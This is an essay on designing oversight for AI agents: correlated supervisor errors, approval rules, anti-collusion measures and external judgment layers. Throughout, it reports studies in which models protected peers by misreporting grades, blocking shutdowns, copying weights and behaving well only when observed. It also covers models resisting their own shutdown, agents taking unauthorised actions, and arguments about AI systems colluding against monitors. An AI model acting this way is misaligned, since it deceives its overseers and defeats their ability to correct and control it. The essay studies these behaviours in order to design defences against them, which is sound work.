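The easiest remedy is to use another developer's model as the supervisor, which can be worthwhile even if that model is less accurate. Suppose the agent mistakes a dangerous part for a safe one 10% of the time. If a supervisor from the same model family makes this mistake equally often, and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the agent's, both are wrong 5.5% of the time. If the supervisor is instead wrong 20% of the time but for unrelated reasons, both are wrong only 2% of the time.

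But supervisors from different developers may still make mistakes for related reasons. Goel and colleagues found their upward trend when they compared models from different developers. A new supervisor may also deliberately side with other AI systems, which is a separate problem. The company should measure how much the supervisors' mistakes overlap, and it can do this with planted defects like those Rahman proposed for keeping supervisors attentive. If two supervisors each miss 100 of 1,000 planted defects and both miss the same 55, their correlation is 0.5. This test covers only the kinds of defect somebody thought to plant, so the overlap on unforeseen ones could be higher.

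Giving the supervisor different evidence seems to me a more dependable remedy than using a different model, because no supervisor can notice that a test is missing if the evidence it sees doesn't reveal the gap. Different evidence helps human supervisors too. An inspector may find a crack that two AI systems explained away if she measures the part herself, but she has little chance if she reads only the agent's summary.

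Human judges bring different training and experience, but they are slow. The agents in Canale and Soulis's simulation reached an average of 17 irreversible steps per run, so a person who spent two minutes on each would need over half an hour per run. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes agents that produce actions faster than their users can meaningfully review them and sometimes conceal failures in their reports. The research institute Data & Society (2026) argues that human oversight will always be necessary because agents fail routinely, but warns that the more smoothly a system runs, the harder its failures are to notice.

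People aren't fully independent of AI systems either. Models learn from human writing, and Goel and colleagues cite research in which recruiters favoured candidates whose skills resembled their own, much as the AI judges did. Human time is probably best spent reviewing a random sample of cases, along with those where the AI supervisors disagree. The random sample is essential because it can catch cases where the supervisors all make the same mistake and therefore don't disagree.

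## AI supervisors that side with other AI systems

Suppose the manufacturer's AI supervisor recognises from the laboratory results that the agent has passed a dangerous part as safe. The supervisor has also read that the company shuts down any agent that fails a review, and it gives the agent a pass. Correlated errors can't explain this, because the supervisor read the results correctly and still favoured the agent, for whatever reason.

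A company can tell a supervisor's honest mistakes from favouritism by keeping the evidence the same and changing what happens to an agent that fails. Suppose the supervisor lets through 10 of 100 planted defects when failure has no consequences, and 35 of the same 100 when failure means shutdown. About 10 of the 35 are probably honest mistakes, and the other 25 look like favouritism. Better evidence might reduce the honest mistakes, but it won't help with the other 25 because the supervisor already caught those defects when failure had no consequences.

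### Protecting another AI system

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers. Each model worked for a fictional AI company and had some responsibility for another AI agent, its "peer". In some scenarios, the model graded the peer's work, which the researchers had designed to fail, and a failing grade meant the peer would be shut down. In others, it looked after a server that held the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and following its instructions meant losing them. Nobody told the models to protect the peer.

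The researchers varied how well the model and its peer had worked together in the past. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a later replication, reports that the records listed a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative peer, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. The model might find this history in a company file during the task, find it in both the file and its instructions, or retrieve it from a summary of its own memories.

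All eight models protected the peer in some runs. They misreported its performance, interfered with its shutdown, followed instructions only when they expected people to be watching, or moved its weights to safety. They protected cooperative peers more often, but also did so for peers they recognised as uncooperative. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Google's Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of a friendly peer in 99.7% of runs, and that Gemini 3 Pro saved the peer's weights in up to 97%. These are the highest rates from many combinations of model, scenario and peer, so they don't estimate how often a typical supervisor would protect a peer.

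Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly instead. It called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal is much less dangerous than a false pass, because the company at least learns that it needs another supervisor.

### Protecting itself when a peer is present

Some of the most striking numbers in this research are about a different behaviour, in which a model resists its own shutdown. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, gave four models decisions about shutdown under three conditions. The model evaluated itself with no mention of a peer, evaluated itself with a peer in the picture, or evaluated the peer. The first two conditions show how a peer's presence affects self-preservation, and Potter and colleagues made a similar comparison:

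| Model | Study | Resisted its own shutdown, no peer | Resisted its own shutdown, peer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yang | 2% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | Yang | 1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Potter and colleagues | 1% | 31% |

A company that catches its supervisor passing bad work will want to replace it, and these figures suggest that a supervisor may be harder to replace if it works alongside other AI systems. One reason Gemini 3 Flash gave for resisting was that its own shutdown would leave the peer without a partner. None of the figures shows a supervisor going easy on an agent.

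In the third condition, Yang also found that some models protected the peer. But the four models fell into three groups: those that overrode the instruction, those that refused on ethical grounds, and those that complied fully.

### A replication with a human employee

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated part of the experiment on five of the eight models. In most scenarios, the models again gave more protection to peers with a better history. The size of the effect was less consistent. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

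The replication also tested whether the models favour AI systems in particular, by keeping the history the same but replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would lose his job if the model gave him a low score. Across the four models tested, there was no significant difference in how they treated the employee and the AI peer. That makes solidarity among AI systems a less likely explanation. This is only partly reassuring for the manufacturer, because a supervisor that is lenient towards everyone still lets the dangerous part through.

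In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, larger models tended to protect peers less, though the decline wasn't steady. Longer reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

The replication also followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of its training. The sum of the rates of the four kinds of misconduct hardly changed, at 16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%. But the rate of saving the peer's weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of behaving well only when observed rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer who tested only for saved weights would have concluded that training had removed most of the problem.

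### Why the models might do this

Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the original research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know the cause. The models may be playing a role, repeating patterns from their training text, or applying a norm against harm too broadly. They may also have some real tendency to preserve other systems. Some critics suspect that the staged setting produced the result, because models can sometimes recognise a test. *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* quotes Potter's reply that the researchers had never claimed the models had a genuine motive.

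Two simpler explanations, that the prompts provoked the behaviour or that the models misunderstood the task, look unlikely. Google DeepMind researchers reported in March 2026 that models in earlier experiments had resisted their own shutdown largely because their prompts stressed how important the goal was, and that this resistance almost vanished without such language. Song says her prompts contained none. In 99% of the runs in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning acknowledged a conflict with the instructions and gave a justification, although this figure relies on another AI model's classification of the transcripts.

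Of the remaining explanations, a special loyalty to AI systems predicts more protection for an AI peer than for the employee, which the replication didn't find. A norm against harm predicts similar protection for both, and so does role-play, since characters in fiction often save a colleague.

Experimenters could separate these two explanations by telling the supervisor that the company archives the agents it shuts down and can restore them later. If the supervisor is trying to prevent harm, it should then protect the peer less. Experimenters could also replace the peer with an ordinary spreadsheet program. A supervisor that protects the program too is probably just reluctant to delete things.

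Testing whether the models are playing along with a story requires a more realistic setting. Potter and colleagues ran one scenario in software that companies use to build real agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently saved the peer's weights, but the company and the peer were fictional. Secrecy is also a clue to why the models act this way, because a norm against harm explains an open refusal better than it explains a falsified grade.

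Song argues that the practical implications are the same whatever the cause. The damage is the same, since customers receive the same defective part, but the remedy may differ. Promising to archive agents might help if the supervisor is applying a norm against harm. It would do little if the supervisor is acting out a story about a doomed colleague. In that case, the company might do better to leave out the colleague's fate and ask only whether the part meets the standard.

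There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had built a message board without permission and taken unauthorised actions to help one another. This shows that agents can cooperate against their instructions, but not that a supervisor would protect an agent it was supposed to report.

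### Whether far more capable systems would collude

The models in these experiments got nothing in return for protecting a peer. A separate worry is that AI systems much more capable than people would make deals with each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues that 20 such systems with 20 different goals would cooperate and leave humanity out.

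In one of his examples, an AI system whose only goal is to make staples designs a new technology, and another whose only goal is to make paperclips checks the design for danger. The designer could commit to sharing the universe equally with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify this commitment by reading the designer's code, it has a reason to approve. People can't join the deal because they can't reason reliably about such code. Verifiable promises would also remove the prisoner's dilemma that Kofman and Lawarrée used to keep two supervisors honest.

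Paul Christiano's *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015) shows how hard it is to rule out deals between AI agents. In his example, two agents can each steal a cookie every day. A stolen cookie is worth 1 to the thief, but if the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 and the other agent gains 1. If each agent can commit to interfering only if the other does, both will steal and neither will interfere, even though interfering always brings a gain that day and so seems enough to deter theft.

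Even if the designer makes such commitments impossible, the agents can still reach a truce because they meet every day. An agent that breaks the truce gains 2 that day, 1 from its own cookie and 1 from interfering, but gains nothing afterwards if the stealing then stops for good. Keeping the truce brings 1 every day, which is better if each agent values tomorrow's payoff more than half as much as today's.

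The designer could let the supervisor and the agent meet only once, but they might still coordinate by reading each other's reasoning, sending signals through anything they can observe about each other, or predicting each other by simulation. The designer has to find and block every one of these routes, because a single missed route would be enough.

Christiano nevertheless wasn't convinced that collusion is inevitable, because of how developers train models. An agent that colludes by not interfering gives up a gain now for the sake of later ones. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, makes many small changes to a model, each of which would have improved its score on the current case. If interfering would have scored better in that case, training pushes the model towards interfering, even if it earns less reward later.

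He supports this with a theorem that, under favourable mathematical conditions, a model trained over many rounds scores nearly as well as any fixed alternative would have on the same cases. A model that kept letting thefts pass would score clearly worse than one that always interfered, so training shouldn't produce it. The argument is strong when developers reward each of the supervisor's verdicts separately. It is weaker for systems trained on the final outcome of long tasks, which can reward an early sacrifice.

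Eric Drexler thinks designers can prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he restates his earlier argument that collusion is easier when the systems are few and similar, communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly, and all know that these conditions hold. It is also easier when their plan can succeed even if one defects. Designers can reverse each of these conditions, and Drexler argues that they often have other practical reasons to do so.

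The manufacturer could, for instance, give its test results to ten models with different training. Each would answer one question about one part and keep no memory of it. None could contact the others or find out which agent had written the summary, and any one could raise the alarm. Drexler would leave the important choices to people, advised by AI systems that compete to find problems in each other's plans.

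Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so examples of arrangements that fail don't refute him. Yudkowsky answers that if 20 systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, they may find a way to cooperate that no human designer thought of. Drexler replies that systems clever enough to deduce that the others exist would also deduce that some of them have the job of exposing collusion, which makes colluding risky.

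Much of the disagreement is about what the systems would be like. Yudkowsky imagines systems that pursue long-term goals in the world, while Drexler imagines specialised tools that answer questions. Drexler's case is more convincing for a tool that checks one test file than for a supervisor that follows an agent for months, remembers what it did and discusses it with colleagues. But the manufacturer may need the long-term supervisor, because one that sees a single file at a time can't notice harm spread over many small steps.

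Nobody can settle the dispute by experiment until such systems exist. The results on peer-preservation are only slight evidence. They support Drexler's advice to limit shared history, since models protected a peer more when they had a better history with it. But they also show that a supervisor may protect an agent without any deal, in which case making deals difficult doesn't help.

### Borrowing from human anti-collusion measures

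*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* sorts the measures that people use against collusion into penalties, rewards for confession, monitoring, changes to market rules, and governance, and proposes a version of each for AI systems. In 2016, for example, the European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices, but MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. An AI platform could similarly waive the penalty for the first system that reports a joint cover-up.

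Collusion between AI systems is hard to deter with punishment or expose through confession. A developer can change a penalised model slightly and release it again under another name, which makes the threat of future punishment less effective. An AI system may also collude without representing its behaviour as collusion anywhere, in which case it has nothing to confess.

The paper does cite some successful tests of ways to reduce collusion. In one, pricing agents on a simulated platform learned to keep prices high, and a large enough penalty for charging more than the market average brought their collusion close to zero. In another, collusion among language-model agents fell when there were more of them and their algorithms were more varied. But both tests involved competing agents, and a supervisor that spares an agent isn't setting a price, so it can't be penalized for charging more than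 the market average.

The paper recommends separating oversight from operation, so that the team that improves an agent's performance doesn't also decide what counts as a violation. It offers this as a principle and reports no trial with AI supervisors. The peer-preservation scenarios suggest that one way to apply it is to let a supervisor do nothing but submit grades. The supervisor may still inflate a grade, but it can't interfere with the shutdown or move the weights.

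Human regulators rotate staff between posts so that they don't adopt the outlook of the industry they watch. For AI systems, the paper suggests rotating model versions, partners and oversight arrangements. An AI supervisor with no memory of earlier jobs has no attachment to the agent from them, so the company may only need to withhold the history. Potter and colleagues didn't test rotation, but in their comparison of peers, the models protected even uncooperative ones to some extent. A supervisor with no good memories of an agent should therefore protect it less, but may still protect it. That supervisor would also know nothing about the agent's previous failures.

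The paper also proposes overseers with no stake in the task, rewarded only for spotting suspicious coordination. Removing the stake protects against ordinary bribery, so it is worth doing. But it can't be enough, because the critics that inflated their peers' grades had no stake in the peers' survival either. Rewarding a supervisor for catching violations is a stronger measure, but somebody has to verify the reports.

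### Hiding names from the supervisor

Another idea is to hide from an AI supervisor which model it is evaluating. Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, tested this on TRUST, his system for rating political statements. Three AI evaluators, one critical, one balanced and one charitable, score each statement from −2 to +2 on three qualities. If they disagree enough, TRUST shows each evaluator the others' scores and reasons and lets it revise its own scores.

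Dietrich measured how far the evaluators moved towards each other. If one evaluator scores a statement 0 and the other two score it −1 and 0, the average of the other two is −0.5. If the first evaluator then changes its score from 0 to −1, the revision counts as +1 because it is in the direction of that average. A revision in the opposite direction would count as −1.

He compared the average movement with the other models' names visible to the evaluators and with them hidden. With three copies of GPT-5.2, it was 0.65 with the names visible and 0.57 with all hidden. With three copies of a Claude model, it was 0.24 and 0.21, and with three copies of a Gemini model, 0.47 and 0.43. With one model of each kind, it rose slightly from 0.39 to 0.42.

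The paper's abstract presents this as evidence that mixed groups are more robust, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Dietrich ran the visible-names version twice for each group, and in two of the four groups those two runs differed by more than the apparent effect of hiding the names. The evaluators converged about as much with names hidden as with names visible, so they were probably responding mainly to the scores and arguments. No model faced shutdown in this experiment, so we can't tell from it whether hiding names would stop a supervisor from protecting an agent.

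### A supervisor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed a more radical remedy in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories that might explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability. Its developers would not train it to imitate or please people.

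Such a system could serve as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Before the agent approved a part, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the approval would cause serious harm. If the limit were 1% and the estimate 3%, the surrounding system would block the approval. The Scientist AI would have no goal that the agent's survival could help it achieve, and it would treat a story about a loyal colleague as evidence about what people write rather than an example to follow.

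Bengio and his colleagues presented this as a research plan and did not test a complete guardrail. One open question is whether developers can train a very capable predictor without it acquiring goals. Even if they can, the manufacturer could withhold the failed test from the predictor or raise the limit from 1% to 5%.

### Testing the supervisor before using it

Until somebody shows that one of these designs works, a company can at least choose its supervisor by experiment, since models differ a good deal. It can give each candidate the actual job, plant some failures, and check whether the candidate's verdicts change when an agent's shutdown depends on them. It can also read the candidate's written reasoning, as Song recommends. The Kimi models often stated there that they were departing from their instructions, but this check works only as long as models keep writing such things down.

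The company would have to repeat the test whenever the supervisor might have changed, and it may not be able to tell from outside when that has happened. After publishing their paper, Potter and colleagues retested Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up and got different results. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* suggests that Google may have changed the model behind the same name.

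## Requiring several parties to approve an agent's actions

The manufacturer's agent decides to release a batch of parts, and three supervisors review the decision before it takes effect. One objects. Whether the parts ship depends on the approval rule, which sets how many objections block an action.

Under a veto rule, one objection blocks an act. Under majority rule, two of the three parties have to object. The most permissive rule blocks an act only if all three object, so the agent can go ahead with one approval.

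Suppose each supervisor misses 10% of harmful acts and wrongly objects to 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent:

| Approval rule | Harmful acts that get through | Harmless acts blocked | Supervisors the company must silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 10% | 5% | 1 |
| Two, either may veto | 1% | 9.75% | 2 |
| Two, both must object | 19% | 0.25% | 1 |
| Three, any may veto | 0.1% | 14.3% | 3 |
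| Three, majority decides | 2.8% | 0.7% | 2 |
| Three, all must object | 27.1% | 0.01% | 1 |

Requiring approval from a majority of three supervisors lets through fewer harmful acts and blocks fewer harmless ones than relying on a single supervisor. Giving each of the three a veto stops even more harm, but when harm is rare, it blocks many more harmless acts for each additional harmful one it stops. If 10 acts in 10,000 are harmful, moving from majority rule to a veto stops another 0.27 harmful acts on average and blocks about 1,350 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if a harmful act is about 5,000 times as bad as a wrongly blocked one. Launching a weapon by mistake could easily be that much worse than a delay, but paying a refund by mistake couldn't.

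These differences shrink when supervisors make the same mistakes. By the joint-miss formula given earlier, a correlation of 0.5 between two supervisors' errors raises the share of harmful acts that get past a veto from 1% to 5.5%. It also lowers the share of harmless acts blocked from 9.75% to about 7.4%, because the two supervisors often object to the same ones.

Giving several supervisors a veto makes bribery harder, because the company has to bribe all of them to get a harmful act approved. But a veto also lets a corrupt supervisor demand money for approving harmless acts. If releasing a safe product would earn the company 50, she can threaten to block it and demand almost that much. Under majority rule, she would need a colleague to help her block it.

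The rule can also change how honest supervisors vote. The political economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed this in 1998 for juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. Their votes would suggest guilt, so she may vote to convict even when her own reading of the evidence favors acquittal.

A veto rule has the same structure, because the agent needs everyone's approval. Suppose three supervisors each test a doubtful release, half of such releases are harmful, and one supervisor's test raises an alarm. Her result alone makes the release about 95% likely to be harmful. But her veto changes the outcome only if the other two found nothing, and in that case the chance of harm is about 17%. She may therefore approve despite the alarm, and if all three reason this way, their approvals become weak evidence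 that the release is safe. Each supervisor should record what her own test found, and the rule should combine the results.

### Letting the other side of a deal check the agent

When the manufacturer's agent orders steel, the supplier has its own reasons to check that the agent is allowed to spend the money. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) uses this incentive in its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) of November 2026.

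An independent registry would link every AI agent to a person or company that answers for it. Each company would run a program called a "legal interlock" beside its agent. The program would check each act against the applicable contracts and policies, then allow it, deny it or refer it elsewhere, for instance to a responsible person. A service called a control plane would record the agent's current authority and could revoke it. A company could run its own control plane or use somebody else's.

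In the steel order, the manufacturer's interlock checks the agent's spending limit, and the supplier's interlock separately checks the agent's authority and the terms of the contract. Either interlock can block the order. Each signs a record of its verdict, and software on both sides compares the records. For most acts, this comparison happens afterwards, so it doesn't delay the deal.

For more serious acts, the companies can agree on a "conjunction clause". The act then requires a credential split among several interlocks, each of which releases its piece only if it approves. The clause can require every piece, which gives each party a veto, or two of three, which lets a majority decide. Blycha and colleagues compare this to a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. A commander's half had to match the ruler's half before he could mobilise fifty or more armoured soldiers, unless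 beacon fires signalled an emergency. Their modern version would require both a commander and a legal officer to approve certain military strikes.

An attacker who takes over one company's interlock still can't complete an act that needs the other company's piece. For ordinary acts, the records should reveal the problem, but only after the damage. Blycha and colleagues also list what remains exposed:

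- acts that only a company's internal rules cover;
- acts that involve no other registered party;
- records that an interlock forges or withholds;
- collusion between the two companies;
- a control plane whose operator is dishonest or unavailable.

A loyal agent's misconduct can easily belong on this list. If the agent leaves a failed test out of a summary, no other company is involved. If it sells the defective parts to a retailer who profits from them, both interlocks may approve the sale. Blycha and colleagues accept that a contract between two companies may not cover harm to a stranger, who would then have to rely on ordinary law. The other party to a deal protects its own interests, so a conjunction clause would protect customers only if somebody who represents them, such as a safety regulator, held one of the pieces.

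One part of AULA limits the damage a bad supervisor can do. An AI component would learn from the decisions of the person responsible for the agent, but it could only deny an act, narrow the agent's authority or ask for further approval. It couldn't allow anything the written rules forbid, so outside parties would keep whatever protection those rules gave them even if the component made mistakes or colluded with the agent.

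That protection depends on the drafting. Blycha and colleagues give the example of an agent that stays within its spending limit and trades only with approved partners, but whose prices mislead customers. AULA would let another evaluator judge such conduct against a general standard, but only if someone thinks to include that standard.

AULA is a design that nobody has yet shown to work. Blycha and colleagues say that their claims about preventing failures still need a formal specification and an explicit account of possible attacks, and they plan to run simulations. They also invite governments and companies to commercial discussions, so they have a stake in its adoption. The closest evidence they cite comes from Flinders University in Australia, where researchers put a layer of fixed rules around four AI models that gave government advice. The rules improved all four models, but the researchers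 recommended them only for single answers, not for agents.

### Putting the judge outside the company

In AULA, a company can run the program that checks its own agent. Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that judging one's own AI system isn't governance, just as a football team can't referee its own match. He points out that leading AI companies set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, run the tests and decide whether to deploy, and that outside regulators depend on the companies' reports.

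Sawaf's alternative is a "judgment layer" between an AI system and its users. Every instruction would pass through this layer before reaching the system, as would every answer or action before taking effect. The AI company would run the system, an outside body would run the layer, and governments would write the rules. Outsiders could inspect the layer's decisions. Sawaf compares this with financial audits and drug approvals, where outside bodies also see inside the organisations they judge. Unlike those, his layer would have to work continuously and at the speed of the AI system.

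This would help against a loyal agent, because the company couldn't dismiss the supervisor or overrule her. But the layer would still be one supervisor with a veto. Anyone who compromised it could let harmful acts through or block harmless ones everywhere at once. Its operator would also see what everybody asks their AI systems, which is a lot of power to give one body. A second approver outside that body would still be useful.

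Sawaf leaves open who should run the layer, how that body would get its authority, and how countries would coordinate. These gaps matter most when the principal is a government, because a head of state who uses loyal agents to seize power could write the layer's rules himself. The proposal also excludes AI models that run locally or in isolated environments, so the manufacturer could avoid the layer by running its agent on its own computers.

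Sawaf's argument about definitions doesn't settle whether internal checks prevent harm, and those checks can still catch an agent that deceives the company. His stronger argument is that when a system judges itself, whatever corrupts the system also corrupts the judgement. That is a good reason not to rely on self-evaluation alone, although Canale and Soulis's results show that self-evaluation has some value. Sawaf's argument is structural, and he leaves experiments for later work.

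### Dividing detection from punishment

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, ran an experiment in a simulated market where two AI agents, each running a firm, repeatedly choose how much of two goods to produce. Producing more of a good lowers its price. The agents can't talk to each other, but each can see past output and profits. If each specialises in one good and leaves the other to its rival, both can charge more.

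The researchers divided enforcement between two programs. The "Oracle" checks the firms' output and market shares for signs of collusion, using fixed thresholds rather than a language model. When it finds a probable violation, the "Controller" applies the sanction set out in a public rulebook called the "governance graph". The graph lists the steps from a warning to a fine to a temporary suspension, and the ways back to good standing. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. A permanent log records every step.

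They compared this with a market that had no rules and one in which the agents' instructions merely prohibited collusion. Each condition had 90 runs, spread over six pairings of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI:

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
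| Average collusion, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings, but the written prohibition had little effect. With two copies of GPT-5 Mini, average collusion rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when the instructions prohibited it. The design relies on the expected penalty being at least as large as the extra profit from colluding, like the fine that can keep a supervisor honest. The agents still broke the rules often. The Controller imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction.

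The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers measured collusion by the same two things the Oracle punished, high market concentration and specialisation. An agent that found another way to keep prices high could have avoided both the fine and a bad score. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also warn that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a two-firm market leaves out much of real business.

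The researchers ran both programs. In a real market, different bodies could run the Oracle and the Controller, but punishing a violation would require the Oracle to report it and the Controller to act on the report. A second approver, by contrast, could stop a violation that the first one missed. If the Oracle and the Controller each fail 10% of the time, independently, 19% of violations go unpunished, the same as when two supervisors must both object. Dividing the roles protects firms against invented accusations more than it protects customers against collusion.

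The public rulebook helps if one of the two programs is compromised. Because the firms' output is public in the simulation, anybody with the market data could recalculate the Oracle's thresholds and notice that it should have raised a case. People outside the manufacturer could not make the same kind of check, because they have never seen its test results. The system also acts after the harm, so it suits repeated overcharging better than the release of one dangerous part.

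### When an extra guard lowers security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people wanted more guards at nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article, that more guards could make the plants less secure. He gave three reasons: the guards may fail together, each may put in less effort, and the people in charge may feel safer and take greater risks.

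Guards can fail together because they share a weakness, but an additional guard can also be the threat. If each guard has an independent 1% chance of being a thief's accomplice, a plant with 20 guards has an 18% chance of employing at least one. Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards assassinated her in 1984. This is a reason to let an AI agent's extra supervisors stop an act but not perform it. A supervisor who can only object can't steal a model's weights, as one with full access to the servers might.

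Sagan's point about effort depends on how much effort drops. Suppose a lone checker catches 90% of defects and misses 10%. Two independent checkers do worse than this if each catches less than about 68%, since the share they both miss is then more than about 0.32 × 0.32, or 10%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they do worse once each catches less than about 83%.

A simple model shows how effort could fall that far. Suppose a supervisor's payoff rises by 1 whenever anybody catches a defect, and falls by *e*²/1.8 for the effort of catching a share *e* of defects. Working alone, she chooses to catch 90%, because catching more would lower her payoff. With a colleague, her effort matters only for defects the colleague misses, so each catches about 47%, and together they catch about 72%. A third supervisor raises the total to only about 74%.

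This changes if each supervisor gains only from defects that she catches herself. Each then goes back to catching 90% of defects, and two together catch 99%. Rewarding only whoever reports first makes two supervisors harder to bribe, but has an intermediate effect on how much they catch, because a supervisor who finds a defect may still lose the reward to her colleague. If each is first half the time when both find the same defect, each settles at catching about 62%, and together they catch about 86%. A scheme that makes bribery harder can therefore leave two supervisors catching fewer defects than one would alone. The company could instead pay each supervisor for every defect she catches, even if her colleague reports it first, or use planted defects to measure each supervisor separately.

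The people in charge may respond to extra safeguards by taking greater risks. Each booster joint on the space shuttle Challenger had two rubber rings, one as a backup. Managers kept approving launches after hot gas had damaged rings on earlier flights, partly because they trusted the backup. On a cold morning in 1986, both rings in one joint failed.

The more independent two supervisors are, the more extra risk it takes to cancel the benefit of having the second. If adding the second cuts the share of harm missed from 10% to 1%, the company would have to attempt ten times as many risky acts before as much harm got through as with one supervisor. If shared mistakes leave 5.5% missed, fewer than twice as many would be enough. Greater risk-taking is therefore most dangerous when people wrongly believe their safeguards are independent.

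### What happens when people double-check

Experiments support the worry about effort, although they don't show that a second check is useless. For the 2023 paper *Lean Back or Lean In?*, Dietlind Helene Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch asked 42 people to find defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half saw boards that a robot had apparently already checked. When the robot missed five defects near the end, the people working with it found an average of 3.3, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. Both groups searched for about the same time, so the people working with the robot may have been looking without paying full attention.

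A randomised trial in 2018 found that a second check helped nurses catch medication errors. Amanda Douglass and colleagues had pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient and planted two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong vial. With a single check, 9% of the nurses caught the wrong dose, compared with 33% with a double check. For the wrong vial, the figures were 54% and 100%. The trial had only 43 pairs, so these figures are imprecise. In some cases, the second nurse talked the first out of acting on an error, which suggests that a second opinion can also lead someone to drop a correct objection.

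Evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, but only 36 got an independent one. Usually one nurse told the other what to expect. For the doses that required a double check, the study found no clear link between double-checking and fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check without having to, but the study was observational, and nurses who volunteer for an extra check may be more careful anyway.

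A second check can also be reserved for the cases that need it. In 2023, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported on a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 80,000 women. For half of the women, two radiologists read each scan. For the other half, an AI system rated the scans, and usually only the riskiest were read by two radiologists rather than one. Screening with the AI system detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and took 44% fewer readings. The AI system also marked suspicious areas, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of choosing which scans got a second reader. But it shows that requiring two people for every case isn't always the best use of their time.

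### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act applies a rule of this kind to remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face recorded by a security camera. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Either person can therefore prevent action by refusing to confirm.

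The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether somebody is who they claim to be, such as a phone that recognises its owner. It also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception could remove the protection where people need it most.

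The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, reports the new dates for high-risk AI systems.

The Act doesn't require the two people to be independent of each other in appointment or pay. Its preamble says that they may come from the same organisation, that one of them may be the person operating the system, and that automatic records of their separate checks in the system's logs could be enough. So the rule is better suited to catching honest mistakes than to resisting an employer who wants a particular answer.

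Even honest approvers may make the same mistake. In a 2014 experiment by David White and colleagues, Australian passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed somebody else. If two such officers made independent mistakes, both would accept a wrong photograph only about 2% of the time. But a face-search system returns the people who look most like the person on camera, so its false matches are often lookalikes who could fool both officers. The second officer should at least decide before she learns what the first decided.

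### One person who has to answer

The strongest practical argument for a single supervisor is that everyone knows whom to blame. When several people approve a harmful act, each can say that she relied on the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Approvers who don't expect to answer for a decision don't have much reason to examine it closely.

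Dividing a penalty among supervisors makes them more likely to skip checks. Suppose a lone supervisor expects a fine of 6 if she skips a check, and she considers the effort of checking as bad as a fine of 3. She will do the check. If three supervisors share the fine equally, each expects to lose only 2, so all of them may skip it. Dividing the penalty weakens protection against bribery less, because the company also has to divide the bribe.

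A single supervisor who follows an agent for months can also notice harm spread over many small acts. Three approvers may miss it if each sees only a third of the acts. Each additional approval takes time. In an example from Baum and colleagues, an agent handles dozens of letters an hour for the head of a research group, and a second approver would double the work of checking them.

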